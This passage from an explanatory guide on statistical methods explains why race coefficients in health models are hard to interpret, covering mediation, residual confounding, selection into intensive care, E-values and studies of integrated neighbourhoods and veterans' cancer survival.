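| Plus childhood neighbourhood | 3.20 | −0.34 |
| Plus the woman's own education | 3.17 | −0.03 |

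The gap of 3.74 units is about 10 kilograms for a woman 1.65 metres tall. The model predicts that the gap would be 3.20 if Black women had grown up with the same mix of maternal education and neighbourhoods as White women, and 3.17 if they had also had the same schooling as White women from similar childhoods. The three variables together account for 0.57 units, or 15 percent of the original gap.

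Schooling could have a large effect on weight even though the last step is small. The disparity mediated by schooling is the effect of schooling multiplied by the difference in schooling between the groups, so it will be small if Black and White women from similar childhoods reached similar levels of schooling. The order of the steps also matters. Because mothers' and daughters' schooling are correlated, the daughters' schooling would probably have accounted for more of the disparity if it had entered the model first.

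The remaining 3.17 units don't measure biology either. The model leaves out income, wealth, food prices, working hours and stress, and years of schooling are a rough measure of what a school provided. The result suggests only that, if the model's assumptions hold, equalising these three measures would leave most of the gap in place.

### What the calculation assumes

The mediated disparity has a causal meaning only if the model includes every important common cause of the social variable and the outcome. Childhood illness, for example, can lower a person's adult earnings and shorten their life. If the data do not record it, the model's estimate of the effect of earnings will include some of the harm done by the illness. VanderWeele and Robinson do not estimate an effect of race, so they do not need the standard assumption in mediation analysis that nothing unmeasured affects both race and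 the outcome.

Some common causes are consequences of how society treats a racial group. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* (Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman, 2021) discusses this problem for air pollution. Income affects people's health partly through where they live, and so the air they breathe, and partly in other ways. If a model omits income, it attributes some of income's effect to pollution. If it includes income, the race coefficient leaves out the part of the disparity that runs through income. Ordinary regression is biased either way. Benmarhnia and colleagues recommend alternatives such as g-computation, which predicts outcomes under a changed level of pollution while leaving incomes unchanged.

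The troublesome variable can also be genetic. *The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization* examined whether inflammation helps explain racial disparities in dementia. Black participants more often carried the gene variant APOE-ε4, which is associated with both inflammation and dementia, so the researchers repeated their analysis with a method that allows for such a variable. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Louisiana's industrial corridor, warns that studies of race can't easily satisfy the assumption that no such variable exists, because the long social history of race may have introduced unmeasured factors.

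Causal decomposition analysis, a recent family of methods, deals with this by sorting variables according to their purpose. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, studied 25,287 Black and White patients with high blood pressure in the Johns Hopkins primary care system. They asked how far the disparity in blood pressure control would shrink if doctors were equally ready to start, increase or add medication. Their variables fell into three sets:

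- Age and sex defined a fair comparison of outcomes.
- Current blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and other clinical facts defined a fair basis for treatment.
- Insurance, neighbourhood deprivation and the number of earlier visits helped to estimate the effect of treatment, but did not excuse any difference in treatment or outcome.

The method then assigned each Black patient a treatment decision drawn at random from those doctors made for White patients with the same age, sex and clinical facts. About six months after the visit, 53 percent of Black patients and 48 percent of White patients had uncontrolled blood pressure. The disparity was 5.5 percentage points after adjustment for age and sex, and equalising treatment left it almost unchanged.

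That is unsurprising, since Black patients were only 1.9 percentage points less likely to have their treatment stepped up. Even if stepping it up lowered a patient's chance of uncontrolled blood pressure by 20 points, equal treatment would remove only about 0.4 points of the disparity. The finding also applies only to people already in regular care, because patients needed at least two visits with high readings in the previous year to be included. It doesn't show what would happen if more people could see a doctor.

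### Adjusting away the pathway

Over-adjustment means controlling for a mediator when the question is about the whole disparity. *Types of predictor variables*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Yehia and colleagues adjusted for several demographic variables and concluded that race was not associated with deaths from the disease. Katikireddi and colleagues replied that this was mistaken. If Black patients die more often because they are poorer, a model that holds poverty constant will show no racial difference in risk, even though the disparity in deaths is real.

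Bundy and colleagues' adjusted ratio of 1.00 for early death is evidence about how much of the disparity social factors explain, subject to the reservations about illness already described. It does not show that Black and White Americans die early at the same rate.

Over-adjustment can also hide part of the pathway a researcher set out to measure. Benmarhnia and colleagues review a study of how much air pollution contributes to racial differences in artery wall thickness. The study adjusted for blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol. If pollution thickens arteries partly by raising blood pressure, that adjustment removes some of pollution's contribution from the estimate. A developer can avoid this by checking each candidate variable against the diagram and leaving out any that lie between the pathway of interest and the outcome.

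### Reading every coefficient as an effect

A regression table lists race, income, neighbourhood and weight one above the other, which encourages readers to compare their coefficients. Epidemiologists call this the Table 2 fallacy because such results usually appear in a paper's second table. The adjustments that give one coefficient a causal meaning may be wrong for another.

Suppose that living in a poor neighbourhood raises systolic blood pressure by 5 points, 2 through stress and 3 through weight gain. A model that includes both neighbourhood and weight will give neighbourhood a coefficient of 2, while a model without weight will give it the full 5. A reader who sees only the first model might conclude that weight matters more than neighbourhood, although the neighbourhood caused the weight gain.

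The older decomposition methods that economists use have the same weakness. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, from 1973, multiplies each variable's coefficient by the difference in its average between groups, and reports the results as shares of the gap. Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers typically treat all the variables alike, and don't choose them so as to adjust for a particular variable's confounders and leave out its consequences. The shares then describe associations, and it is hard to infer from them what an intervention would do.

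The race coefficient is often a by-product of this kind. Benmarhnia and colleagues examined 15 North American studies of air pollution. Six included race to adjust the estimate of pollution's effect, and few of the 15 explained what the race coefficient was supposed to mean. The researchers in those six studies designed their models to estimate the effect of pollution, so it would be a mistake to read the race coefficient as the effect of race.

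### Groups that barely overlap

Adjusting for income means comparing Black and White people with the same income. If the data contain almost no such pairs at some income levels, the regression extends its line from other income levels. Statisticians call the requirement for comparable people positivity, or overlap. The formula for the remaining disparity depends on this requirement because it uses the average outcome in group A at every level of *m* that occurs in group B.

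Benmarhnia and colleagues describe a study of premature birth by Messer and colleagues, who found that estimates of the effects of segregation and poverty rested on little or no data in some places. Law and custom had kept segregation and poverty together, so few neighbourhoods had the combinations of the two needed to estimate their separate effects. Messer and colleagues call this structural confounding. A larger sample from the same places would help little if the missing combinations hardly exist.

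A simple check is to divide income, wealth or neighbourhood deprivation into ten bands and count the people from each group in each band. If the richest band holds 900 White patients and six Black patients, the model's estimate for wealthy Black patients is mostly extrapolation. The developer can restrict the comparison to bands where both groups are well represented and state that the result applies only to people in those bands.

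### Patients who reach the hospital

Hospital data include only people who were admitted, and how people come to be admitted can differ by race. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 severe cases of a disease, with a 20 percent risk of death, and 100 mild ones. In group B, family doctors treat the mild cases early and nobody dies of them. Group A has few family doctors, so its mild cases get worse and end up in intensive care, where 4 percent of them die. Intensive care therefore has 20 deaths among 100 patients from group B and 24 among 200 from group A. The death rate there is lower for group A (12 percent) than for group B (20 percent), even though more people in group A died.

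Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, found a similar pattern in two countries. They analysed 1,035,890 intensive care patients in Australia, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous, and 38,844 Black and White patients at one Boston hospital. They divided the difference in hospital death rates into three parts, which the table gives as percentage points added to the minority group's death rate.

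| Part of the difference | Australia, Indigenous compared with non-Indigenous | Boston, Black compared with White |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders (age and sex; also postcode-based status in Australia) | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Mediators (diagnosis, severity, type of admission; also chronic illness in Boston) | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct effect | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The total effects have opposite signs in the two countries, but each part has the same sign in both. The direct effect is the surprising part, because minority patients were more likely to survive than comparable majority patients. Plečko and colleagues think biological resilience is an unlikely explanation, because the advantage appeared in patients admitted for medical reasons but not in surgical patients, and because Indigenous Australians and Black Americans have very different ancestry.

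They propose instead that poor access to primary care leads to less severe cases entering intensive care, as in the invented example. Indigenous Australians were 182 percent more likely than other Australians of the same age to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14 percent less likely to enter for planned surgery. The survival advantage tended to be larger in the age and admission groups where Indigenous people were most over-represented (a correlation of 0.45). Indigenous patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care.

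This evidence favours selection over biology as the explanation but does not prove that selection is the cause. The correlation is based on 12 combinations of age and admission type, and the researchers had no data on how common each disease was in the population. The results changed little when they removed up to 5 percent of patients, those with the fewest counterparts in the other group, so poor overlap between the groups does not seem to be the problem.

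The label "confounder" is also questionable here. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger at admission, which the researchers attribute to chronic illness and poor access to care. If so, age at admission is partly a result of disadvantage, and so is an adult's postcode. The 1.8 points in the first row may therefore reflect selection too.

Selection can reverse an association even when access to care is equal. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than babies of non-smokers overall, but less often among babies with low birthweight. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017) gives the usual explanation, which is that a non-smoker's low-birthweight baby must be small for some other reason, possibly a birth defect, that is more dangerous than the effect of smoking. Comparing patients within a hospital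 can mislead in the same way when groups arrive for different reasons, so a developer should compare admission rates with the local population before interpreting any race coefficient from hospital records.

### Can race be a cause?

VanderWeele and Robinson's reading avoids a long dispute about whether race has effects. The statistician Paul Holland argued that causes must be things that could, in principle, be treatments in an experiment. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for researchers, quotes his slogan, "no causation without manipulation". Race would not count as a cause under this standard, because nobody can assign people to a race.

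Daniel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example. Someone claims that a group of White people would have had a 20 percent lower risk of a disease "had they been Afro-Caribbean". The claim could mean that they had different genes from conception, that Afro-Caribbean families had raised them, or that strangers saw them differently. Each version would give a different number, and we can't tell from the data which one the speaker means.

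Some researchers therefore study something that an experiment could change. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, focus on other people's perception of a person's race instead of the person's race itself. A researcher can send doctors case notes that differ only in the patient's stated race and compare the treatments they recommend. This measures discrimination by those doctors at that moment, but not the effects of what happened to real patients earlier in life.

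Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of separable elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. They recommend both experiments with racial cues and studies of people within one group who differ in a single element that can change. The research on African American adults whose blood pressure fell after they moved to less segregated neighbourhoods is close to the second design. As an alternative to their main reading, VanderWeele and Robinson offer a stronger one, similar to Sen and Wasow's, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of its specified components.

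Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses the approach but doubts that it fully answers the original question. He suggests that such studies change the conditions in which people encounter race, which seems different from changing race itself. This may be an advantage for a developer, because a hospital or a government can act on those conditions.

Other researchers reject Holland's rule. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that a variable is a cause if other things respond to it, whether or not anyone can change it on its own. The pressure of a gas changes only when its volume, temperature or quantity does, yet people sensibly discuss how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl defines a variable's effect by imagining a minimal change to it that leaves everything else intact.

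This answer works well for tyre pressure, and probably for obesity, but it is less helpful for race because people disagree about what "everything else" includes. If race consists partly of how others treat a person and where their family could live, a change that left those things intact would not fully change the person's race. Pearl's argument supports saying that race can be a cause, but it does not give a particular coefficient a clear meaning. Daniel and colleagues likewise distinguish between whether something causes a disease and how large its effect is. They call the dispute "something of a storm in a teacup" for epidemiologists, who mostly want to describe disparities, reduce them or measure the effects of racism.

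A more damaging criticism is that the direct effect of race depends on which mediators a researcher chooses. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) considers two researchers who agree that a segregated job market lowers Black workers' wages. One draws the job market as a separate mediator, and the other leaves it inside the arrow from race to wages. They agree on every fact but will report different direct effects of race, and so different amounts of discrimination. *Direct Effects* concludes that choosing mediators means deciding what counts as part of race, which statistics cannot settle. *Causal agnosticism about race* goes further and recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring one often fail.

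A developer can report a race coefficient without taking a side on what causes the difference if the report states which circumstances the model holds equal. For example, other researchers can test the claim that "Black women's average body mass index would still be 3.17 units higher if these measures of childhood circumstances and schooling were equal." The statement "Being Black raises body mass index by 3.17 units" leaves out the comparison that produced the number.

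## Test whether the unexplained remainder could be biological

Researchers often adjust a racial gap in health for income or schooling and suggest that the remainder is genetic. People have made this argument about unexplained differences in lung function, and could make it about the 3.17 units of body mass index that schooling and childhood circumstances left unexplained. Because the argument works by eliminating social causes, it is only as good as the adjustment. If an income variable captures half of poverty's effect on people, the model will attribute much of the other half to race.

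Residual confounding is bias that remains after adjustment because the data record a social factor badly or not at all. Strictly speaking, adult income is usually a mediator rather than a confounder, but measuring it badly has the same effect on the race coefficient.

### How social variables fall short

Kaufman, Cooper and McGee (1997), in *Socioeconomic status and health in blacks and whites*, identified four sources of residual confounding: broad categories, measurement error, area averages and indicators that mean different things in different groups. Their simulations and published examples showed that this confounding biases results towards the conclusion that race has an effect of its own. They considered genetic conclusions drawn from such results "generally unwarranted".

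Broad income categories hide differences between the people in them. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* lists where the top income category began in American surveys, which was $25,000 in one and $50,000, $75,000 and $84,000 in three others. White households in a top category will usually be richer than Black households in it, and a model that treats them as equal will attribute the effect of that difference to race. The same review reports that racial disparities in health are often largest at high incomes, which these surveys record least well.

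Measurement error is the most familiar of the four. People round their income or decline to give it, and their income in a single year may not be typical.

Area averages are common in hospital data because hospitals know patients' addresses but seldom their incomes. Everyone in a census tract where a quarter of residents are poor gets the same score, even if the Black residents are poorer than their White neighbours. *On the Validity of Using Census Geocode Characteristics* tested such averages by linking two national surveys to census data, and found that the averages tend to exaggerate effects, though not always. A large coefficient for neighbourhood income therefore doesn't show that the model has adjusted properly for each person's own income.

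Indicators that mean different things in different groups are harder to fix, because the recorded number can be accurate. Black and White households with the same income have very different wealth, and in Himmelstein and colleagues' study, adjusting for wealth removed the excess deaths that remained after adjusting for income. Education has a similar problem. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that employment discrimination leaves members of racial minorities with lower incomes than White people with the same education or even the same occupation. *Analysing the socioeconomic determinants of hypertension in South Africa* suggests that education may measure social status differently in each racial group there, because the country long ran separate school systems.

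### The poverty example with an unreliable flag

In the earlier invented example, adjusting for poverty removed the whole disparity of 4.5 percentage points. Suppose the data instead contain only a poverty flag, which correctly marks 70 percent of poor people and wrongly marks 10 percent of everyone else. Race still has no effect, and the risk is still 20 percent for poor people and 5 percent for everyone else.

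In group A, the flag correctly marks 280 of the 400 poor people and wrongly marks 60 of the other 600. The expected number of cases among the 340 flagged people is 280 × 20% + 60 × 5% = 59, a risk of 17.4 percent. The same steps give the other rows.

| Group | People | Actually poor | Ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flagged | 340 | 280 | 59 | 17.4% |
| A, not flagged | 660 | 120 | 51 | 7.7% |
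| B, flagged | 160 | 70 | 18.5 | 11.6% |
| B, not flagged | 840 | 30 | 46.5 | 5.5% |

Members of group A now appear to have a higher risk than members of group B with the same flag. To find the remaining disparity, give group A the same share of flags as group B, which is 16 percent:

Group A's risk with group B's flags: 0.16 × 17.4% + 0.84 × 7.7% = 9.3%

Remaining disparity: 9.3% − 6.5% = 2.8 percentage points

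More than 60 percent of the original disparity remains because the flag misclassifies some people and race helps to identify them. Among people without a flag, 18 percent of group A and 4 percent of group B are poor. Among people with one, the shares are 82 and 44 percent. A model that uses race to predict illness is therefore using it as a proxy for poverty.

The less reliable the flag, the more the model relies on race.

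| Poor people flagged | Other people flagged | Remaining disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| 90% | 5% | 1.2 points |
| 70% | 10% | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 20% | 4.1 points |
| 30% | 30% (no information) | 4.5 points |

*Mismeasurement and the resonance of strong confounders* found that misclassifying 15 percent of people could make a variable with no effect appear to change risk by as much as 50 percent. The example is consistent with this, since its flag misclassifies 15 percent of people (300 of 2,000) and leaves group A with a risk that looks 43 percent higher. According to the paper, only strong confounding produces this much bias. The confounding in the example is strong because poverty is four times as common in group A and multiplies the risk by four. A weaker social factor would leave a smaller false effect.

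### Why more data and flexible models do not solve the problem

A larger sample reduces random error, but the 2.8 points are not random. Kaufman (2008), in *Epidemiologic analysis of racial/ethnic disparities*, explains that a confounded association does not approach the true effect even in an infinite sample. As with the race-only model, more records would make the wrong explanation look more certain.

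A more flexible model does not help either. If the inputs are race and the poverty flag, the data contain only four groups, and a regression with an interaction already reproduces the risk in each, so a neural network would produce the same four numbers. It could do better with more columns, such as insurance and missed appointments, because these might show more clearly who is poor. But that improvement would come from the extra information, and a simpler model might gain nearly as much from it. Training also does not stop the model from using race while race still improves its predictions.

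Kaufman doubts that adjusting for any list of variables could make Black and White people in a racially divided society comparable in everything except race. That seems right for studies of innate predisposition, where the list would have to cover a lifetime of circumstances. It is less of a problem in studies of whether doctors prescribe fairly, because researchers mainly need to adjust for the facts the doctors had.

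### A survival gap in cancer trials

Clinical trials seem to avoid the problem, because everyone in a trial is supposed to receive the same treatment. *Racial Disparities in Cancer Survival Among Randomized Clinical Trials Patients* (Albain, Unger and colleagues, 2009) covered 19,457 patients in 35 American trials, of whom 2,308 were African American. Black patients had worse survival in four groups, after adjustment for factors such as cancer stage.

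| Cancer | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | Ten-year survival, Black patients | Ten-year survival, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast, before menopause | 1.41 (1.10 to 1.82) | 68% | 77% |
| Early breast, after menopause | 1.49 (1.28 to 1.73) | 52% | 62% |
| Advanced ovarian | 1.61 (1.18 to 2.18) | 13% | 17% |
| Advanced prostate | 1.21 (1.08 to 1.37) | 6% | 9% |

Adjusting further for education and income made little difference. Senior author Dawn Hershman's university announced the result as *African-American Patients With Breast, Ovarian, And Prostate Cancer Face Survival Gap* (Columbia University Medical Center, 2009), and the headline continued "Biological Or Genetic Factors Implicated". Hershman suggested that genes might change how patients process chemotherapy drugs or make their cancers more aggressive. She also listed other illnesses, which often have social causes,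 among the possible biological factors.

Twelve years later, a team that again included Hershman and Joseph Unger studied 41,109 patients in 55 trials run by the same network, now called SWOG. In *Persistent Disparity*, Unger, Moseley and colleagues (2021) found that, after adjusting for age, sex and race, patients from the most deprived fifth of areas died at 1.28 times the rate of patients from the most affluent fifth. The ratio was still 1.22 after they also adjusted for insurance, clinical risk and rural residence. Unger called the result surprising and dismaying in SWOG's *Trials Don't End Disparities for Poorest* (2021).

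Equal treatment within a trial had therefore not made patients' circumstances equal. Unger and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may get less supportive care, or less treatment after the trial's treatment ends, and that stress, smoking and undetected differences in health may also contribute. They note that studies outside trials found an excess of about 60 percent in deprived areas, so trials may remove about half the harm. That estimate is rough because the studies measured deprivation differently.

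The later study undermines the genetic explanation but does not disprove it, because it does not show that adjusting for deprivation would close the racial gap. Albain and colleagues also found no significant racial difference in lung cancer, colon cancer, lymphoma, leukaemia or myeloma, where one might also expect to see a general effect of poverty. This is a reasonable argument for studying the biology of breast, ovarian and prostate tumours, but it is weaker than it seems because a non-significant difference need not be zero and social disadvantage may do more harm in cancers that need years of follow-up.

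Other researchers have made similar claims from more limited social data. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to be smart about socioeconomic status in studies* criticises a paper in *Nature Medicine* that proposed a variant of a clotting gene as a reason for African Americans' lower survival with heart disease. The paper called race an "independent predictor of survival" even after socioeconomic factors were considered. Its evidence came from a study that ranked people's status by their neighbourhood's home values and median income, and left out access to doctors, heart procedures and medication use.

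Even perfect social data would not fully justify this kind of argument. Kaufman, Millikan and colleagues (2000) made this point in a letter to the *American Journal of Epidemiology* about a prostate cancer study. They asked readers to imagine an absurd scenario in which people were assigned their race at random. Researchers could then estimate the total effect of race, but splitting it into biological and non-biological parts would still require unrealistic assumptions about what else affects both the social variables and the disease.

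### Add better social measures

The most direct check is to add better social variables and see whether the race coefficient changes. *Individual income and race-associated differences in prostate cancer mortality* did this with data from a statewide cancer registry. After adjustment for stage, tumour grade and PSA (a blood marker), Black men were more likely than White men to die of prostate cancer. When the model also included insurance, area deprivation and an estimate of each man's income based on his home value, mortality was similar in the two groups.

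This is good evidence that the race term reflected social differences that the clinical variables did not account for. It does not show exactly how much of the gap was social, because home value is a poor guide to a renter's income and the registry had no data on other illnesses.

A coefficient that hardly changes is harder to interpret. The new variable may be irrelevant, or it may have the same flaws as the old one, as a second neighbourhood average would. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position* describes research by Braveman and colleagues on new mothers in California. The size and statistical significance of the racial disparities depended on whether the model used income or education, and on how it categorised them. A developer should therefore report the race coefficient under several reasonable choices, including any that leave it large. The variables must also pass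 the tests in the previous sections, because adding a consequence of the illness can make the coefficient fall for the wrong reason.

### Correct for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a variable is wrong, they can estimate what accurate data would have shown. The error rates can come from a smaller sample in which researchers interview patients about their finances and compare the answers with the flag. In the example, the number of flagged people in any group is:

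flagged = 0.70 × poor + 0.10 × (everyone − poor)

Rearranging this gives the number who are actually poor:

poor = (flagged − 0.10 × everyone) / 0.60

In group A, 340 of 1,000 people have a flag, so (340 − 100) / 0.60 = 400 are poor. Of the 110 people who are ill, 59 have a flag, so (59 − 11) / 0.60 = 80 are poor. The risk among poor people in group A is 80 / 400, or 20 percent. The same calculation for group B gives 20 / 100, also 20 percent. The risk among everyone else is 5 percent in both groups, so the false effect of race disappears.

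The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the developer believed the flag caught 80 percent of poor people when it actually caught 70, about 1 point of disparity would remain. The formula also assumes that the flag is equally reliable for ill and healthy people, which is doubtful if staff ask about money mainly when a patient is very sick.

Errors that differ by race can reverse the result. Suppose the flag were perfect in group A but missed half of the poor people in group B, with no false alarms in either group. Only 5 percent of group B would be flagged. Adjusting group A to the same flagged share would lower its risk to 5.75 percent, so it would look healthier than group B by 0.75 percentage points. The bias therefore tends to run in the direction Kaufman, Cooper and McGee describe, but not always, and a developer should measure error rates separately in each group.

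### Calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be

Often the missing factor is not in the data at all. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong it would have to be to produce the remaining disparity. Suppose that a factor multiplies the risk of disease by *k*, and that a share *p*A of group A and *p*B of group B have it. If nothing else differs between the groups, the ratio of their risks will be:

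ratio = [1 + *p*A × (*k* − 1)] / [1 + *p*B × (*k* − 1)]

In the example, poverty has *k* = 4 and shares of 0.40 and 0.10. This gives a ratio of 2.2 / 1.3, or about 1.7, which matches the original disparity.

The E-value is a common summary of this kind of calculation. For an observed risk ratio *R* above 1, it is:

E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

With the unreliable flag, *R* is 1.43 and the E-value is about 2.2. An unmeasured factor could explain the whole remainder if it were at least 2.2 times as common in group A and multiplied the risk by at least 2.2. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The misclassified poverty in the example is easily strong enough to do this.

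Single factors in real data are often much weaker. In Bundy and colleagues' survey, 34.9 percent of Black adults and 15.4 percent of White adults were food insecure, and food insecurity had a hazard ratio of 1.20. If that hazard ratio is treated as a risk ratio, the formula gives a ratio of only about 1.04. But several social factors can act together, and the E-value applies to their combined strength, so one weak factor does not show that social factors are too weak to explain a large remainder.

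A factor cannot produce a ratio larger than its own effect. In the cancer trials, area deprivation had a hazard ratio of 1.28, so it could not by itself account for the ratios of 1.41 to 1.61 in breast and ovarian cancer. But Unger and colleagues measured deprivation by postcode, and each patient's own circumstances, measured accurately, might show a larger effect.

### A remainder does not prove a social cause either

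Suppose instead that the poverty flag in the example is perfect, and that members of group A more often inherit a trait that raises their risk. If the trait raised group A's risk by about 50 percent among the poor and 40 percent among everyone else, the data would contain the same four risks as before: 17.4, 7.7, 11.6 and 5.5 percent. A developer could not determine from those data alone which explanation was true. An E-value would not help, because the unmeasured factor it describes could be a gene.

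Residual confounding can also create false evidence of a social cause. *Dangers of residual confounding* found that any two of cognitive ability, family background and education were associated after adjustment for the third. According to the paper, errors in measuring the third variable are a more likely explanation for these associations than the discrimination someone might infer from one of them.

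Some racial disparities have mainly biological causes. Kaufman cites melanoma, a skin cancer that in 2001 affected 21.5 in 100,000 White men in the United States and 1.1 in 100,000 Black men. Few people would doubt that skin colour explains most of this difference. He also discusses cystic fibrosis, a lung disease that almost always develops in people who inherit two copies of a particular mutation. The mutation is more common among White Americans.

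Neither conclusion depends on what remained after adjusting for income. Black and White Americans are exposed to roughly similar sunlight, and the environment has almost no influence on who develops cystic fibrosis, so social differences could not plausibly have produced these gaps. Kaufman points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to deaths from cystic fibrosis, because income and medical care affect how long patients live.

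## Look for evidence that separates social from biological causes

Social and biological causes are harder to separate for most diseases than for melanoma and cystic fibrosis, because ancestry and living conditions differ together. Plant breeders can grow two strains in a common garden, with the same soil and weather, so any average difference between the strains must be genetic. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can raise children that way. Researchers instead look for places where people of different ancestry live in similar conditions, or where people of similar ancestry live in different ones. They can also look for the genes themselves.

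### Integrated neighbourhoods in Baltimore

The Exploring Health Disparities in Integrated Communities study (EHDIC) compared Black and White residents of two adjacent census tracts in southwest Baltimore. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position*, the population had to be at least 35 percent Black and at least 35 percent White to qualify, and the Black-to-White ratios of median income and high school graduation rates both had to be between 0.85 and 1.15. Interviewers measured the blood pressure of about 1,500 adults and asked them questions from national surveys, so that the researchers could compare the racial gap in Baltimore with the national gap.

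The results for diabetes come from *Environmental and Socio-Economic Factors as Contributors to Racial Disparities in Diabetes Prevalence*.

| Survey | Black adults with diabetes | White adults with diabetes | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, 2003 | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.61 (1.26 to 2.04) |
| Southwest Baltimore | 10.5% | 10.1% | 1.07 (0.71 to 1.58) |

The gap closed because White residents of the two tracts had much more diabetes than White Americans in general. This suggests that bad conditions can raise White people's risk to the level usual among Black people. Oddly, Black residents had no more diabetes than Black Americans elsewhere, even though the area was poor, with a median income of about $24,000.

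Selective migration may explain the smaller gap in Baltimore. White families who could afford to leave the area had decades to do so, and those who stayed may have been unusually poor or sick. For Black families, the same area could have been an improvement on where they lived before. Black and white residents with equal incomes might therefore have had very different histories. The sample was also small, and the interval for Baltimore runs up to 1.58, so the study cannot rule out a gap almost as large as the national one.

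The racial gap in hypertension was smaller among people living in similar conditions, but it did not close. *Social context as an explanation for race disparities in hypertension* (Thorpe, Brandon and LaVeist, 2008) compared the same Baltimore residents with a national sample. Black people's odds of hypertension were about 2.0 times those of White people nationally and 1.4 times in Baltimore.

### Similar neighbourhoods across the country

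Two tracts in one city are a narrow basis for a conclusion about the United States. *Health Care Expenditures for Black and White US Adults* (Dean, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to health spending, using data on 7,062 adults in 2,238 census tracts. It grouped the tracts into five bands using the segregation index described earlier, which subtracts the number of low-income Black residents from the number of high-income White residents. In the middle band, Black and White residents' annual spending differed by only $79 after adjustment for income, insurance, health and other factors. In the most privileged band, Black residents spent $2,145 less than White residents.

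The $79 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Its interval runs from $1,187 less to $1,345 more, and Black residents of the middle band had 0.47 times the odds of having any health spending. The index is also close to zero wherever most people have middling incomes, whatever the racial mix, so a tract in the middle band may not be integrated. In the most privileged band, Black and White residents lived in different conditions. Median family income was about $73,000 for Black residents and $90,000 for White residents, and 9.4 percent of Black residents had no insurance, compared with 3.5 percent of White residents.

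Smith, McCleary and Thorpe (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Hypertension Prevalence within US Gentrifying Neighborhoods*, studied 887 adults in areas where incomes, rents and education levels were rising. Hypertension was 26 percent more common among Black residents after adjustment for age and sex, and further adjustment for education, income, employment and insurance did not change that figure. These results suggest a racial disparity in hypertension, although the paper concludes that there was none in these areas.

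The difference lost statistical significance only when the model also included weight, diabetes, smoking, exercise and self-rated health. Living conditions probably affect hypertension partly through some of these factors, so adjusting for them is the over-adjustment discussed earlier. Even then, the estimated difference was 15 percent, with an interval from 6 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

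### Gaps that persist in better-off neighbourhoods

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Hailu, Reeves and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Disinvestment and Racial Disparities in Early Hypertension Onset Among Women*. They studied 15,313 Black and White women who joined a national stroke study at age 45 or older. They divided the women's census tracts into thirds by a score based on incomes, home values, investment income, education and types of job. They then estimated the median age at which hypertension began.

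| Neighbourhood disinvestment | Black women | White women | Gap | Gap after adjustment for income, education and employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55.6 years | 65.0 years | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| Moderate | 53.9 years | 62.4 years | 8.5 years | 9.0 years |
| High | 52.6 years | 59.8 years | 7.3 years | 8.0 years |

Black women in the best-off third of neighbourhoods developed hypertension about four years earlier than White women in the worst-off third. The gap between Black and White women in similar neighbourhoods was slightly wider in better-off places. Adjusting for weight, smoking, exercise, insurance and depression reduced that gap to between 6.4 and 7.1 years, mostly by lowering the estimates for White women. Some research finds a similar pattern with income. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position* cites a clear health disadvantage among African Americans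 even in households with incomes of $175,000 or more.

These results make it unlikely that a person's current income and neighbourhood explain the whole disparity, but they do not show what does. Hailu and colleagues suggest weathering as one explanation, and add that Black women may gain less from living in a prosperous area because they still face discrimination there. That is plausible, but they did not measure discrimination, and a genetic difference could produce the same results.

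The design also does not rule out ordinary social causes. The researchers recorded each woman's neighbourhood when she joined the study, at an average age of 64. By then, most of the Black women who developed hypertension had probably had it for years. A woman who lived in a prosperous tract at 64 might have grown up in a poor one, so the table does not compare women who lived in the same conditions while their blood pressure was rising. Residential histories from childhood onwards would allow a much better test.

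### Equal access to medical care

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) treats more than nine million US veterans at little or no cost. If unequal access to care causes a disparity, the disparity should be smaller there. *Equity and Cancer Survival Among Veterans Health Administration Patients* (Bullard, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of cancer in this system and pools the results of 29. Among men with prostate cancer, Black veterans died of any cause at 0.94 times the rate of other veterans (interval 0.88 to 0.99) and of the cancer itself at 0.90 times the rate (0.85 to 0.96).

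In the cancer trials described earlier, Black men with advanced prostate cancer had worse survival than other patients, and the university's announcement linked this to biology. If Black men's tumours were inherently much harder to treat, we would expect a survival gap among veterans too.

Veterans are an unusual group, however. The armed forces reject people in poor health, and Black men who enlisted and later stayed with the VHA may have a larger health advantage over other Black men than White veterans have over other White men. Bullard and colleagues call this a possible "healthy Black veteran effect". Selection into intensive care similarly made minority patients there appear to be at lower risk. Twenty of the 29 pooled studies were about prostate cancer, and some probably counted the same men, which would make the intervals too narrow.

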